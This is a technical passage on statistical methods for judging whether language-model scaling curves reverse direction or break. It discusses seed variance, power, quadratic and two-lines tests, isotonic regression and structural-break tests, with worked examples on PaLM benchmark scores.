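Researchers sometimes correct for pseudoreplication with clustered standard errors, which would treat all of a model's answers as one group. The correction is unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. A scaling curve with three to six models has even fewer groups, and a quadratic fitted to four models leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise.

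The direct solution is to repeat each training run with different seeds. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for almost every comparison at up to 3.1B parameters.

### Agreement between families

Testing a second model family adds new observations without retraining the first. If performance truly levels off in every family, each has an even chance of showing a final rise, so the chance that k independent families all show one is 1/2^k. It takes five families to bring this below 5% (1 in 32). If the curves are flat throughout and each family has four sizes, the chance that three independent families all show a U is 1 in 64. Testing other families also guards against problems that new seeds would reproduce, such as a developer having used worse data for one size.

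These calculations require independence, but different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between accurate models, even from different developers. The largest models in different families may therefore be the most alike, and whether a curve recovers depends on those models.

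*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some newer models also train on text that older models wrote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent models. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, found an average correlation of 0.39, and concluded that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the figure above 2.6.

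If the same correlation applied to the ups and downs of scaling curves, five families would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and their agreement on a final rise would be weak evidence against a plateau. But Kohli's figure measures the correlation between errors on individual questions, and the correlation between the shapes of two families' curves could be higher or lower. If five families turn at similar sizes because they learned the same misleading pattern from the same web pages, the reversal is real for models trained on those pages and not a coincidence, but the five families together count as only one demonstration of it.

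Of the 222 subtasks with enough questions to test, Saxena and colleagues found 13 on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of their four families. Given the total number of affected subtasks in each family, only four or five would recur that often if they were scattered independently. Part of this clear excess could be due to subtask size. A case counted only if the margin was at least five questions, which is easier to reach by chance on a subtask with hundreds of questions than on one with 20, so the larger subtasks would tend to recur in any set of families.

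### How many runs a 5-point recovery needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Suppose that scores from repeated training runs at one size have a total standard deviation σ of 2.5 points, and that the test has enough questions for question noise to be negligible. The true score recovers by δ = 5 points between two sizes. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs needed at each size is

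r = 2σ²(1.645 + 0.842)²/δ² = 2 × 6.25 × 6.19/25 = 3.1

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. This rounds up to four. A t-test, which has to estimate σ from the same runs, also needs four.

With one run per size and σ known from elsewhere, the power is only 41%. Under a rule from *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the difference between two single runs should exceed 2.77σ, which is 6.9 points here.

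Showing a U-shaped curve requires evidence of both the fall and the recovery. If each is 5 points and each size has four runs, each test has 80% power, but the chance that both detect a change is only about 70%. This is higher than the 64% expected from independent tests because both tests use the runs at the bottom of the U. Five runs at each of the three sizes, 15 in all, raise that chance to about 80%.

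The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ, so if σ is really 4 points, the formula gives eight runs per size instead of four. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) finds that small pilot studies lead researchers to plan too few runs, and recommends always using more than the calculated number. The estimate also may not hold at other scales. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the number of seeds needed to detect the same difference fell from five to one when the training data increased from 460 to 960 hours.

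### Sizes, seeds or questions

The table gives the power to detect a 5-point recovery between two sizes for different numbers of questions and runs, again using a one-sided test at the 5% level. It assumes a seed standard deviation of 2.5 points and the same question noise as Negation QA, where the difference has a standard error of 3.9 points with 300 questions.

| Questions | One run per size | Four runs per size |
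|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25% | 32% |
| 1,200 | 34% | 61% |
| 12,000 | 40% | 85% |

Extra training runs are mostly wasted if the test has only 300 questions, as are most of the extra questions if there is only one run per model size. Adding questions takes much less compute than adding runs, so it makes sense to add questions first, until the noise from the finite test set is small. In some settings it is already small. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50M model with five seeds, subtracted the noise due to the finite test set, and found that seed effects dominated the remaining noise. The added questions also need to distinguish well between models. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 subtasks of MMLU did this better, relative to the noise, than the full test.

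Running additional seeds is worthwhile when the claim depends on one or two particular sizes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's repeat runs, for example, invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

Adding seeds usually takes less compute at the smaller model size. PaLM 540B took nearly nine times as much compute to train as PaLM 62B, so eight more runs at 62B would take less compute than one more at 540B. If σ is 2.5 points at both sizes and question noise is negligible, the eight small runs would raise the power to detect a 5-point recovery from 41% to 60%, while the one large run would raise it to about 50%. But with only one run at 540B, the power cannot exceed 64%, however many times someone retrains the smaller model.

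Additional sizes are more useful when nobody knows where the curve turns, or when there are wide gaps between the existing models. They also make a U less likely to appear by chance. If scale has no effect on a task, six runs at six different sizes will form a U 4% of the time, compared with 33% for the averages of two runs at each of three sizes. But a perfect U is a strict requirement. If the true curve is a U with steps of 5 points and σ is 2.5, noise will reverse at least one of the five steps about a third of the time, so a test that uses the overall slope on each side is better than one that checks the order.

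Choshen and colleagues advise training more sizes instead of repeating seeds, and call five models "a safe bet". They wanted to predict a large model's loss from a formula in which loss always falls with scale, so models of every size help estimate the same few parameters. A test for a reversal cannot assume such a formula, so a single low score in the middle of the curve could be a narrow dip or an unlucky run. Researchers can distinguish the two only with more runs at that size.

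A reasonable plan is therefore to cover the range with single runs at five or six sizes, then repeat the runs at the apparent bottom and on either side of it. The test should use only the new runs, because the original score at the bottom was low partly by chance. If four models have the same true score and σ is 2.5 points, the lowest of the four measured scores will be about 2.6 points too low on average.

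## Testing whether a curve changes direction

Evidence that a scaling curve is U-shaped has to show that it falls and then rises. Many researchers instead fit a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², and conclude that the curve is U-shaped if c is positive and statistically significant. This test is weaker because a positive c shows only that the curve bends upwards, which is also true of a curve that falls steeply and then levels off.

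### Why a quadratic finds turns that are not there

Simonsohn's *Two-lines* (2017) uses y = log(x) as a counterexample. The logarithm always rises, but more and more slowly. A quadratic that rises and flattens out must eventually turn down, because its second derivative is constant. With data points at evenly spaced x values between zero and some maximum, the quadratic that best fits log(x) peaks at four fifths of that maximum and then falls.

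More data makes this problem worse because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong curve. Simonsohn reports that the quadratic test can have a false-positive rate of 100% in realistic conditions. It can also miss a true U-shape, however large the sample.

The same thing happens with a scaling curve. Suppose four equally spaced models score 60, 40, 32 and 30, each with a standard error of 1 point. The best-fitting quadratic has c = 4.5 with a standard error of 0.5, which is highly significant. The fitted curve reaches its lowest point a little over halfway between the third and fourth models, then rises by 0.8 points by the fourth, even though the scores fall at every step.

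The steep fall at the left-hand end causes the rise at the right-hand end. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) shows the same effect in a survey of 188 workers and their supervisors. A quadratic fit suggested that creativity peaks at a moderate level of AI use, 4.5 on a 7-point scale, and then declines. But 38% of the workers were between 1 and 2 on the scale, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% were between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn dropped the workers at the bottom, the decline at the top disappeared, even though all the data from the top remained. PaLM 1B could distort a quadratic in a similar way, because it had far less training data than the other three PaLM models and sits at the end of the curve.

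### Slopes at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, propose a stricter test that still uses a quadratic. The slope of the fitted curve at any point x is b + 2cx. If the curve is a U within the range of the data, this slope must be negative at the lowest x and positive at the highest. The test has three steps:

1. Fit the quadratic and calculate the slope at each end of the range, with its standard error.
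2. Test whether the slope at the low end is below zero, and whether the slope at the high end is above zero, using a one-sided t-test for each.
3. Conclude that the curve is a U only if both tests are significant at the chosen level.

An equivalent test is to check whether the confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely within the range of the data. A test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval. Lind and Mehlum recommend calculating the interval with Fieller's method, because the more common delta method is reliable only in large samples.

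Their example is the Kuznets curve, the theory that inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. They had 232 observations from 29 countries. Both coefficients of the quadratic were clearly significant, with t-values of 2.77 and 2.89, but the downward slope at the rich end had a t-value of only 1.85, for a one-sided p-value of 0.033. The evidence for a turn was therefore real but weaker than the usual check suggested. The estimated peak was at a log income of 8.60, with a 90% interval from 7.44 to 9.58.

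The test is hard to pass with few model sizes if the noise has to be estimated from the scatter around the curve. A quadratic fitted to four sizes leaves only one degree of freedom, so each slope must be at least 6.3 standard errors from zero. This threshold falls to 2.9 with five sizes and 2.4 with six. If the standard errors are known, the threshold is 1.64 for any number of sizes.

The test's main weakness is that it assumes the true curve is a quadratic, and a larger sample does not fix this. In the example with scores of 60, 40, 32 and 30, the fitted slope at the largest model is +3.7 points per step, with a standard error of 1.6. The one-sided p-value is 0.009, so the test wrongly identifies a curve that only falls as U-shaped.

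The test fails in the opposite way on Negation QA. The four PaLM sizes are almost equally spaced on a logarithmic axis of parameters, and their scores, from smallest to largest, are 43.7, 46.3, 29.0 and 40.0. A quadratic cannot drop and recover that sharply, so the fitted curve misses the 62B score by 7 points. Its slope at the 540B end is only 0.8 standard errors above zero, so the test does not detect a U, although the 540B model scored 11 points higher than the 62B model.

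### The two-lines test

Simonsohn instead fits one straight line to the data below a turning point and another to the data above it. The curve counts as a U if the first line slopes significantly down and the second significantly up. The data need not follow straight lines, because each line only estimates the average slope on its side.

The test must also allow a gap between the two lines where they change over. If the lines are forced to meet, data on one side affect the slope on the other, which was also the problem with the quadratic. Simonsohn found that this constraint can produce a very high false-positive rate.

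The difficult part is choosing where to split the data. In the first version of the test, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, split the data at the turning point of a fitted quadratic. Simonsohn's later simulations found that this was the least powerful of the methods he compared. He replaced it with a rule he calls Robin Hood, because it takes data from the stronger line and gives them to the weaker one. For a U, it works like this:

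1. Fit a flexible smooth curve and find its lowest point.
2. Mark the stretch of x where the fitted curve is within one standard error of that lowest point. The turn could plausibly be anywhere in this stretch.
3. Split the data at the median x in the stretch, fit the two lines, and record the size of each slope in standard errors, z₁ for the left line and z₂ for the right.
4. Move the split to the percentile z₂/(z₁ + z₂) of the stretch, then fit the lines again and test them.

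If z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 6, for instance, the split moves to the 75th percentile. This shifts data from the right line, where the evidence was more than sufficient, to the left line.

The two-lines test can distinguish between cases that look alike when fitted with a quadratic. Researchers studying sports teams had used quadratics to argue that too much talent hurts performance in both basketball and soccer. When they ran the first version of the two-lines test, the downward slope was significant in basketball (p = 0.026) but not in soccer (p = 0.53). On the creativity survey, the current version gives a p-value of 0.81.

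Yair Heller found an example in which the original version of the test had a false-positive rate of about 20%, because the data were noisier on the flat part of the curve than elsewhere. Simonsohn corrected this by using robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary. Tests on scaling curves also need robust standard errors, since seed variance can differ between model sizes.

Robust standard errors need a fair number of observations on each side, and scaling curves have too few. Each line has an intercept and a slope, so two model sizes on each side leave no degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, and eight sizes in total leave only four. Social scientists use the test on much larger samples. For example, *The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences in a Large, International Sample* applies it to more than 16,000 women and finds a reversal at age 30 in the importance they placed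 on a partner's intention to have children. A few dozen separately trained models would be a reasonable minimum for a scaling curve.

### Goldilocks and other flexible methods

*Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood* (Ganz, 2022) fits three curves to the same data: one that can change direction many times ("too hot"), one that cannot change direction ("too cold"), and one that changes direction exactly once ("just right"). Comparing the fits shows whether a turn is needed to fit the data and whether a single turn is enough.

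Ganz compared Goldilocks with the two-lines test on over 200,000 simulated datasets, generated from 405 curves that either rose throughout or followed an inverted U. Goldilocks had a lower false-positive rate and more power, and combining the two methods improved the results further. This is good evidence for choosing Goldilocks over Robin Hood when there is plenty of data, but none of the simulated curves turned twice, as the Negation QA curve appears to.

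Goldilocks is of little use for a curve with four points. If the scores fall and then rise, a curve with one turn can pass through all four exactly. A more flexible curve then cannot fit better, and the exact fit leaves no scatter for judging whether the monotone curve fits significantly worse. Like the two-lines test, the method needs either many model sizes or several runs at each size.

Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, smooths the data just enough to leave a curve with at most one valley and no peaks, then uses simulated data to judge whether a true curve of that shape would plausibly need that much smoothing. The test can reject a U shape but cannot distinguish one from inverse scaling, because a steady fall also has no peaks.

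### A test for three to six sizes

The methods above estimate the noise from the scatter of many observations. With a scaling curve, it is better to measure the noise separately, from the number of questions and repeated training runs, and use the result as a known standard error. This allows a simple test with as few as three models.

Before looking at the scores, choose the model size where the turn should be. Call its score T, the score of a smaller model S and the score of a larger model L. Then calculate

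z(fall) = (S − T)/SE(S − T)

z(rise) = (L − T)/SE(L − T)

and conclude that the curve is a U only if both are above 1.64, the one-sided 5% threshold. The tests are one-sided because the claim specifies the direction of each change. For an inverted U, reverse the signs.

The fall test and the rise test can each use a 5% threshold, because a U requires both to be significant. Running two tests usually calls for a stricter threshold when either result alone would count as a finding, since each test adds another chance of a false positive. If the true curve falls and then levels off, the fall test will probably be significant, but the rise test will be significant by chance at most 5% of the time, so both will be significant at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies if the rise is real and the fall is not. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Lind and Mehlum also rely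 on it.

If there is neither a fall nor a rise, a false detection of a reversal requires both tests to succeed by chance. For three models with equal true scores and equal noise, this happens about 1.2% of the time. The rate would be 0.25% if the two tests were independent, but a T that is low by chance makes both more likely to succeed.

The models compared with T should not be too close to it in size. Kostyshak points out that neighbouring groups near the bottom of a U have similar averages, so comparing them takes a large sample. If there are several sizes on each side, comparing T with the average of all the smaller models and the average of all the larger ones reduces noise. It also avoids the bias towards finding a U that would come from picking the highest score on each side.

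### When the data choose the turning point

Often nobody has specified a turning point in advance, and the obvious one to use is the model with the lowest score. That score is probably low partly by chance, which makes the fall before it and the rise after it look bigger than they are, so the test has to allow for this exaggeration.

One way to test whether a curve changes direction is to find out how large a U-shape would appear by chance if the true curve never turned. Isotonic regression can provide a plausible curve with no turn for this test. It finds the curve closest to the data, by least squares, among all curves that only rise or only fall. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (Guntuboyina and Sen, 2017) reviews this method and versions that allow a single turn.

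This method assumes no formula for the curve, and with four sizes it can be done by hand. To fit a falling curve, it finds neighbouring scores that rise, replaces both with their average, and repeats until no rises remain. If the scores have different standard errors, it uses weighted averages. Statisticians call this procedure the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, and *Nonparametric inference under shape constraints* (2025) notes that the running time grows in proportion to the number of points.

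For Negation QA, the falling curve replaces the first two scores, 43.7 and 46.3, with their average of 45.0, and the last two, 29.0 and 40.0, with their average of 34.5. The best rising curve is nearly flat at about 40 and fits much worse, so the falling curve is the better choice.

The rest of the test is simulation:

1. Generate thousands of sets of scores by adding realistic noise to the fitted curve.
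2. In each set, treat every size except the smallest and largest as a possible turning point. Calculate z(fall) and z(rise) for each, using the averages on either side, and keep the smaller of the two.
3. Record the largest of these values in the set.
4. Do the same for the real scores. The p-value is the share of simulated sets with a value at least as large as the real one.

Smooth-curve methods work similarly. *Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (2024) describes how Wang and Meyer fit a flexible curve, record its most extreme slope in the wrong direction, and compare that slope with what a monotone fit would produce.

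The fitted curve is one of many monotone curves that could have produced the data, and others may produce a false U more often. The worst case is a large fall at the first step followed by a plateau, because every later model except the largest then has its own chance of looking like the bottom of a U. If the noise is independent and equal at every size, these chances are also independent, and the worst-case error rate can be calculated exactly.

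| Model sizes | Possible turning points | Worst-case false-positive rate with a threshold of 1.64 | Threshold needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5% | 1.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 1.95 |
| 5 | 3 | 14% | 2.12 |
| 6 | 4 | 19% | 2.23 |
| 8 | 6 | 26% | 2.39 |

The last column gives a simple rule that needs no simulation. It is safer when the isotonic fit is uncertain, though somewhat less powerful. The penalty for searching is modest because short curves have few places to search.

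### Negation QA

A test of PaLM's Negation QA curve with the turning point fixed at 62B compares the 62B model's score with the scores of the 8B and 540B models. Sampling error alone gives each difference in score a standard error of 3.9 points, if the scores are treated as independent.

| Change | Points | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 62B | −17.3 | −4.4 | 0.000005 |
| 62B to 540B | +11.0 | +2.9 | 0.002 |

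Both exceed 1.64, so the three models form a U if the turning point is fixed at 62B. There is a fair case for fixing it there, because PaLM 62B, at 290 zettaFLOPs, was within the range of compute the contest had already covered, and 540B was the only PaLM model beyond it. Anyone predicting that the contest's falling trends would reverse at larger scale would have expected the rise at the last step. The 8B, 62B and 540B models are also the only three trained on the same amount of data, and a curve with three points can turn only at the middle one. But Wei and colleagues did not record such a prediction before testing the models, so it is worth checking the result without fixing the turning point.

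When the test uses all four sizes and no turning point is fixed in advance, the fall is measured from 45.0, the average of the 1B and 8B scores, and is 16.0 points, or 4.8 standard errors. The rise is still 2.85 standard errors, the smaller of the two. Only about 0.2% of curves simulated from the isotonic fit would reach 2.85, and the worst-case p-value is 0.4%. Searching for a turning point therefore makes little difference.

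Seed variance matters more. If the seed standard deviation is the same at both sizes, the rise is significant only when that standard deviation is below about 3.9 points, and the fall only when it is below about 6.9. The earlier limit of 2.9 for the rise came from a two-sided test, which is stricter. Using the four-size threshold of 1.95 from the table also gives a limit of 2.9.

The one-sided limit for the rise could be from 3.3 to 4.6 points, depending on how much the two models' correct answers overlap. That is above most of the seed standard deviations given earlier for ordinary pretraining, though none of those came from PaLM.

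The initial rise from 43.7 to 46.3 is only 0.6 standard errors, so there is no good evidence that performance changed direction twice. PaLM 540B scored 6.3 points below PaLM 8B, a gap of 1.6 standard errors, so the recovery may have been full or partial.

### Into the Unknown

PaLM's scores on Into the Unknown were 50.4, 49.6, 36.0 and 36.7. The fall of 13.6 points between 8B and 62B is 8.4 standard errors. The final gain of 0.7 points is only 0.4 standard errors. Its one-sided p-value is 0.33, so it is not significant evidence of a U-shaped curve.

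That does not make Wei and colleagues' label of inverse scaling correct. On sampling error alone, the 95% interval for the last step runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 3.8. Performance could still be falling slowly, it could have reached a plateau, or it could have begun to recover. With a seed standard deviation of 2 points, the interval widens to between −5.7 and +7.1. The isotonic fit is no help in choosing, because it replaces the last two scores with 36.35 each and so misses them by only 0.35 points. (The fall has clearly slowed down, but that is a change of slope and needs a different test.)

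Claiming a plateau requires positive evidence. A researcher could decide in advance the largest change that counts as level, then check that the 90% interval for the change lies entirely within that limit. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a larger fall and one against a larger rise. For Into the Unknown, the 90% interval from sampling error is −1.9 to +3.3 points, which would support a plateau with a limit of 4 points but not 3. Adding a seed standard deviation of 2 points widens the interval to −4.6 to +6.0, too wide for a limit of 4.

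More questions alone would not settle whether the curve changes direction. If the true rise is 0.7 points, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 58,000 questions, even without seed variance. With a seed standard deviation of just 1 point and one training run per size, the chance of detecting it would be about 13% however many questions there were.

A different prompt gives a much clearer result. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to each question, the four models scored 49.3, 50.8, 24.3 and 47.9. The score fell by 26.5 points at 62B and rose by 23.6 at 540B, or about 17 and 15 standard errors. That rise would be insignificant only if the standard deviation across seeds were at least about 10 points. These scores are strong evidence of a U-shaped curve when the prompt includes a worked example, but the direction of the change from 62B to 540B without one remains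 unknown.

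## Testing for a break at an unknown model size

On the Into the Unknown task, PaLM's accuracy fell by 13.6 points between 8B and 62B and then hardly changed. The scores cannot show whether the curve reversed direction, but they may show that its slope changed. Economists have tested for such breaks since 1960, but their standard critical values assume long series and are wrong for eight models or fewer. The tests still work with critical values calculated for the actual number of models, or with a separate measurement of the noise.

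### The Chow test

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 applies when the researcher has named the place of the break in advance. For n scores plotted against log size, it has three steps:

1. Fit one straight line to all the scores and add up the squared distances from it. Call the sum RSS₁.
2. Fit one line to the scores before the break and another to the scores after it, and add up the squared distances from both. Call this sum RSS₂.
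3. Calculate F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [RSS₂/(n − 4)].

The numerator is the improvement in fit for each extra parameter. One line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, and two lines have four. The denominator estimates the noise from the scatter that remains around the two lines. The test assumes that the noise is independent, normally distributed and equally large at every size. If so, and if there is no break, F follows the F distribution with 2 and n − 4 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is (RSS₂/RSS₁)^((n − 4)/2).

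The two lines need not meet, so the test can detect a jump, a change of slope or both. It is less good at confirming that the break is where the researcher put it, because a significant result may come from a change elsewhere (Boldea and Hall, 2025, *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*).

### When nobody named the place in advance

Researchers usually suspect a break because the plotted curve seems to have one. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown in output. They picked 1974 because they had already seen the slowdown, so a Chow test at 1974 cannot properly test whether the oil shock mattered. Splitting the sample at its midpoint avoids this bias but will miss many breaks.

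Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to calculate the statistic at every possible break point and use the largest value. This is the sup-F test (sup is short for supremum). Researchers rarely used it for three decades because nobody knew what values to expect by chance.

The statistician R. B. Davies identified the difficulty in 1977. Ordinary theory assumes that the extra parameters have definite values when the null hypothesis is true. If there is no break, the change in slope is zero, but the location of the break has no value because a break of size zero fits equally well anywhere. A search over locations picks the one where noise makes a break look strongest, so the largest F is bigger than the F distribution implies.

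*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the large-sample distribution of the largest statistic for a wide class of models. A correction (Andrews, 2003) gives more accurate critical values from 100,000 simulations. They are for the Wald version of the test, whose statistic in large samples is F times the number of coefficients that can change. For a line with two coefficients, the 5% values are as follows.

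| Share of the data excluded at each end | Wald | F |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.80 | 6.40 |
| 15% | 11.72 | 5.86 |
| 25% | 10.78 | 5.39 |
| 35% | 9.80 | 4.90 |
| 50% (only the midpoint tested) | 5.97 | 2.99 |

The exclusion, called trimming, leaves enough data to fit a line on each side of the break. Trimming also changes the critical value, since searching more places makes a large F more likely by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the amount of trimming before looking at the scores. The usual choice is 15%, for which searching nearly doubles the critical value, from 2.99 to 5.86.

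Because of trimming, the test also cannot find a break just before the largest model, which is often the break people care about. Chow's second test, the predictive-failure test, covers this case. With a single new model, it amounts to fitting a line to the earlier models and checking whether the new score falls outside the prediction interval.

### Why the standard tables fail

A critical value of 5.86 is too low for a short scaling curve, even if the researcher specifies the break's location in advance. With eight model sizes, the 5% critical value for a known break is 6.94, and it rises steeply as the number of sizes falls. Using 5.86 at a single pre-specified location would produce a false positive 6.5% of the time with eight sizes, 15% with six and 28% with five. Searching for the location would raise these rates.

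A Bonferroni correction gives a safe critical value by dividing the 5% by the number of places searched, so three places get 1.67% each. The next table allows a break anywhere that leaves at least two models on each side. Its last column shows the share of the scatter around a single line that the break has to remove, (RSS₁ − RSS₂)/RSS₁.

| Sizes | Degrees of freedom for noise | 5% value of F, known place | Places searched | 5% value of F, Bonferroni | Scatter the break must remove |
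|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | undefined | 1 | undefined | n/a |
| 5 | 1 | 199.5 | 2 | 799.5 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 2 | 19.0 | 3 | 59.0 | 98.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 9.55 | 4 | 26.3 | 94.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 6.94 | 5 | 18.0 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 5.14 | 7 | 12.6 | 80.7% |
| 12 | 8 | 4.46 | 9 | 10.7 | 72.7% |

Like the two-lines test, this test cannot be run with four model sizes, and it is nearly useless with five. It needs about eight to have a realistic chance of detecting a break.

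The Bonferroni values are somewhat too strict because neighbouring places share most of their data, so their F values tend to rise and fall together. The exact critical value is between the value for a break at a known place and the Bonferroni value.

The standard critical values for the sup-F test would not be exactly right even with more models. Boldea and Hall explain that the statistic's usual distribution requires the explanatory variables to have stable averages and variances across the sample. Log model size violates this condition because it increases across the sample. Hansen's stability test excludes variables with a trend for a similar reason. Software can print critical values anyway, which can hide the problem. The Stata command that Ditzen, Karavias and Westerlund (2021) present in *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* uses published values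 that, as they note, require a large sample.

### An example with eight sizes

Suppose eight models, evenly spaced in log size, score 41, 42, 45, 45, 47, 43, 42 and 39. A single line slopes gently down and fits badly, with RSS₁ = 44.07. The researcher decided beforehand to require at least three models on each side of the break, which leaves three possible break locations.

| Break after | RSS₂ | F | p-value if the place was known |
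|---|---|---|---|
| Third size | 8.57 | 8.3 | 0.038 |
| Fourth size | 3.00 | 27.4 | 0.005 |
| Fifth size | 2.17 | 38.7 | 0.002 |

All three are significant at 6.94, the threshold for a break at a known place, which illustrates Boldea and Hall's warning. If a researcher had guessed that the break came after the third size, the test would have appeared to confirm the guess at the 5% level.

The largest F is 38.7. With three possible places for the break, the Bonferroni critical value is 13.5 and the corrected p-value is at most 3 × 0.0024, or about 0.007. Requiring only two models on each side of the break would add two places, with F values of 4.7 and 3.5. The largest F would not change, but the critical value would rise to 18.0 and the bound on the p-value to 0.012.

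The result rejects a single straight line but does not establish an inverted U, because a curve that rose slowly and then quickly could give an equally large F. Here the fitted lines rise by 1.5 points per step and then fall by 2.0, so the natural next step would be to test the two slopes.

A more serious worry is that the noise may be underestimated. The scatter around the two lines implies a noise level of only 0.74 points per score. If the test had 300 questions, sampling error alone would be about 2.9 points. All the models share some of that error, and the shared part adds no scatter, but 0.74 still looks too small. An estimate based on four degrees of freedom can easily be too low by chance. The F test allows for this on average, but a researcher who knows the real noise level should use it instead of the estimate.

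### Using a known noise level

If the standard deviation σ of the noise in each score is measured from the variation across questions and repeated training runs, the statistic becomes (RSS₁ − RSS₂)/σ². When the break location is known in advance, the 5% critical value is 5.99, regardless of the number of model sizes. With k candidate locations, the Bonferroni critical value is 2 ln(20k), which is 8.19 for three locations and 9.21 for five.

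In the eight-size example, adding the break reduces the RSS by 41.9. With σ = 2.9 points, the statistic is about 5, which is not significant even for a break location chosen in advance. After a search over three locations, the break is significant only if σ is below about 2.3 points. The F test's p-value of 0.007 therefore depends heavily on the scores being as precise as their scatter suggests.

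Knowing the noise also makes it possible to test very short curves. With only three PaLM models (8B, 62B and 540B), a bend can appear only at 62B. On the Into the Unknown task, the slope went from −13.6 points a step to +0.7, a change of 14.3 points. This change equals the sum of the outer two scores minus twice the middle score, so its variance is the sum of the outer two variances plus four times the middle one. If sampling error is the only noise, the standard error is 2.8 points and the change is 5.2 standard errors.

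The slope therefore changed for these three models. The change would become insignificant only if the seed standard deviation reached about 2.8 points at each size. Magnusson and colleagues found that it was at most 2 points for most tasks at 1B, so this is reasonable evidence of a break.

The type of break is less clear. PaLM 1B scored 50.4%, close to the 8B model's 49.6%, so the four scores also fit two nearly flat stretches with a drop of about 14 points between them. A fifth model of around 22B parameters would help distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop. It should score about 43% if accuracy declined steadily from 8B to 62B, and near 50% or 36% if accuracy dropped suddenly.

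### Simulated p-values

A simulation can replace the Bonferroni bound with a more accurate p-value. If the noise is normal and equally large at each size, the F statistic does not depend on the slope of the true line or on the amount of noise, so each simulated curve can be eight random numbers from a normal distribution. The rest of the procedure is the same as for an unknown turning point, except that the recorded value is the largest F. In the eight-size example, the p-value must be between 0.0024, the result for testing a single place, and 0.0073, the Bonferroni bound.

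The same method can allow for unequal noise. If the small models vary more between seeds, the simulated scores for those sizes should vary more too.

Boldea and Hall recommend always taking critical values from a bootstrap, which builds simulated data from the real residuals. The version they describe fits one line to all the data, multiplies each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds the results back to the line. It then recalculates the largest F on the simulated data and repeats the process with new random numbers, usually several hundred times. In simulations this works better than the large-sample tables, and it allows for noise that differs between observations.

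The wild bootstrap is limited when there are few models. A common version multiplies each residual by +1 or −1 at random. Eight residuals have 256 sign patterns, and reversing every sign leaves F unchanged, so there are at most 128 different values of F, including the original. The p-value therefore cannot go below about 0.8%. With five sizes it cannot go below about 6%, so the bootstrap could never find a break at the 5% level. Normal random multipliers avoid this limit, but they still rely on five or eight residuals to represent the noise, so simulating from a measured noise level is better.

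### Where the break is

The place with the largest F is the best estimate of where the break is, but other places may fit almost as well. A confidence set contains all the places that the data do not rule out. To construct one, the analyst simulates scores from the two lines fitted at each candidate place and counts how often some other place fits better than the candidate by at least as much as the best place does in the real data. If this happens in fewer than 5% of simulations, the analyst excludes the candidate.

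A large-sample shortcut keeps a break location in the 95% set if n ln(RSS₂/smallest RSS₂) is no more than 7.35. In the example, a break after the fourth size gives 2.6 and is kept, while a break after the third gives 11.0 and is excluded. The set therefore contains breaks after the fourth and fifth sizes, although the cut-off is only approximate with eight models. If each model is eight times as large as the last, the break could be anywhere between the fourth and sixth models, a 64-fold range in parameter count.

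Formulas for these intervals can make them too narrow or too wide. Casini and Perron report in their review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) that the most common method gives intervals that miss small breaks too often. An alternative by Elliott and Müller has more accurate coverage, but its sets can be as long as the whole sample, even when the break is very large. A method based on likelihood ratios, like the shortcut above, often gives wider sets than necessary.

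Casini and Perron note that a larger sample identifies the relative position of a break, but not the exact observation at which it happened. For a scaling curve, this is a reason to train extra models in the range of sizes where the break might be. Misplacing the break by one model matters less when neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of two instead of eight.

### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the sup-F test to several breaks in 1998. For a given number of breaks, they consider every way of dividing the data into segments, fit a line to each segment and choose the division with the smallest total RSS. They provide tests of no breaks against a fixed number, no breaks against any number up to a maximum, and a given number against one more.

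In practice, researchers first test for any break, then for a second, and continue until a test is not significant. Each test adds a chance of error, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test when looking for up to five breaks. The customary requirement that each segment contain at least 15% of the data limits the search to five.

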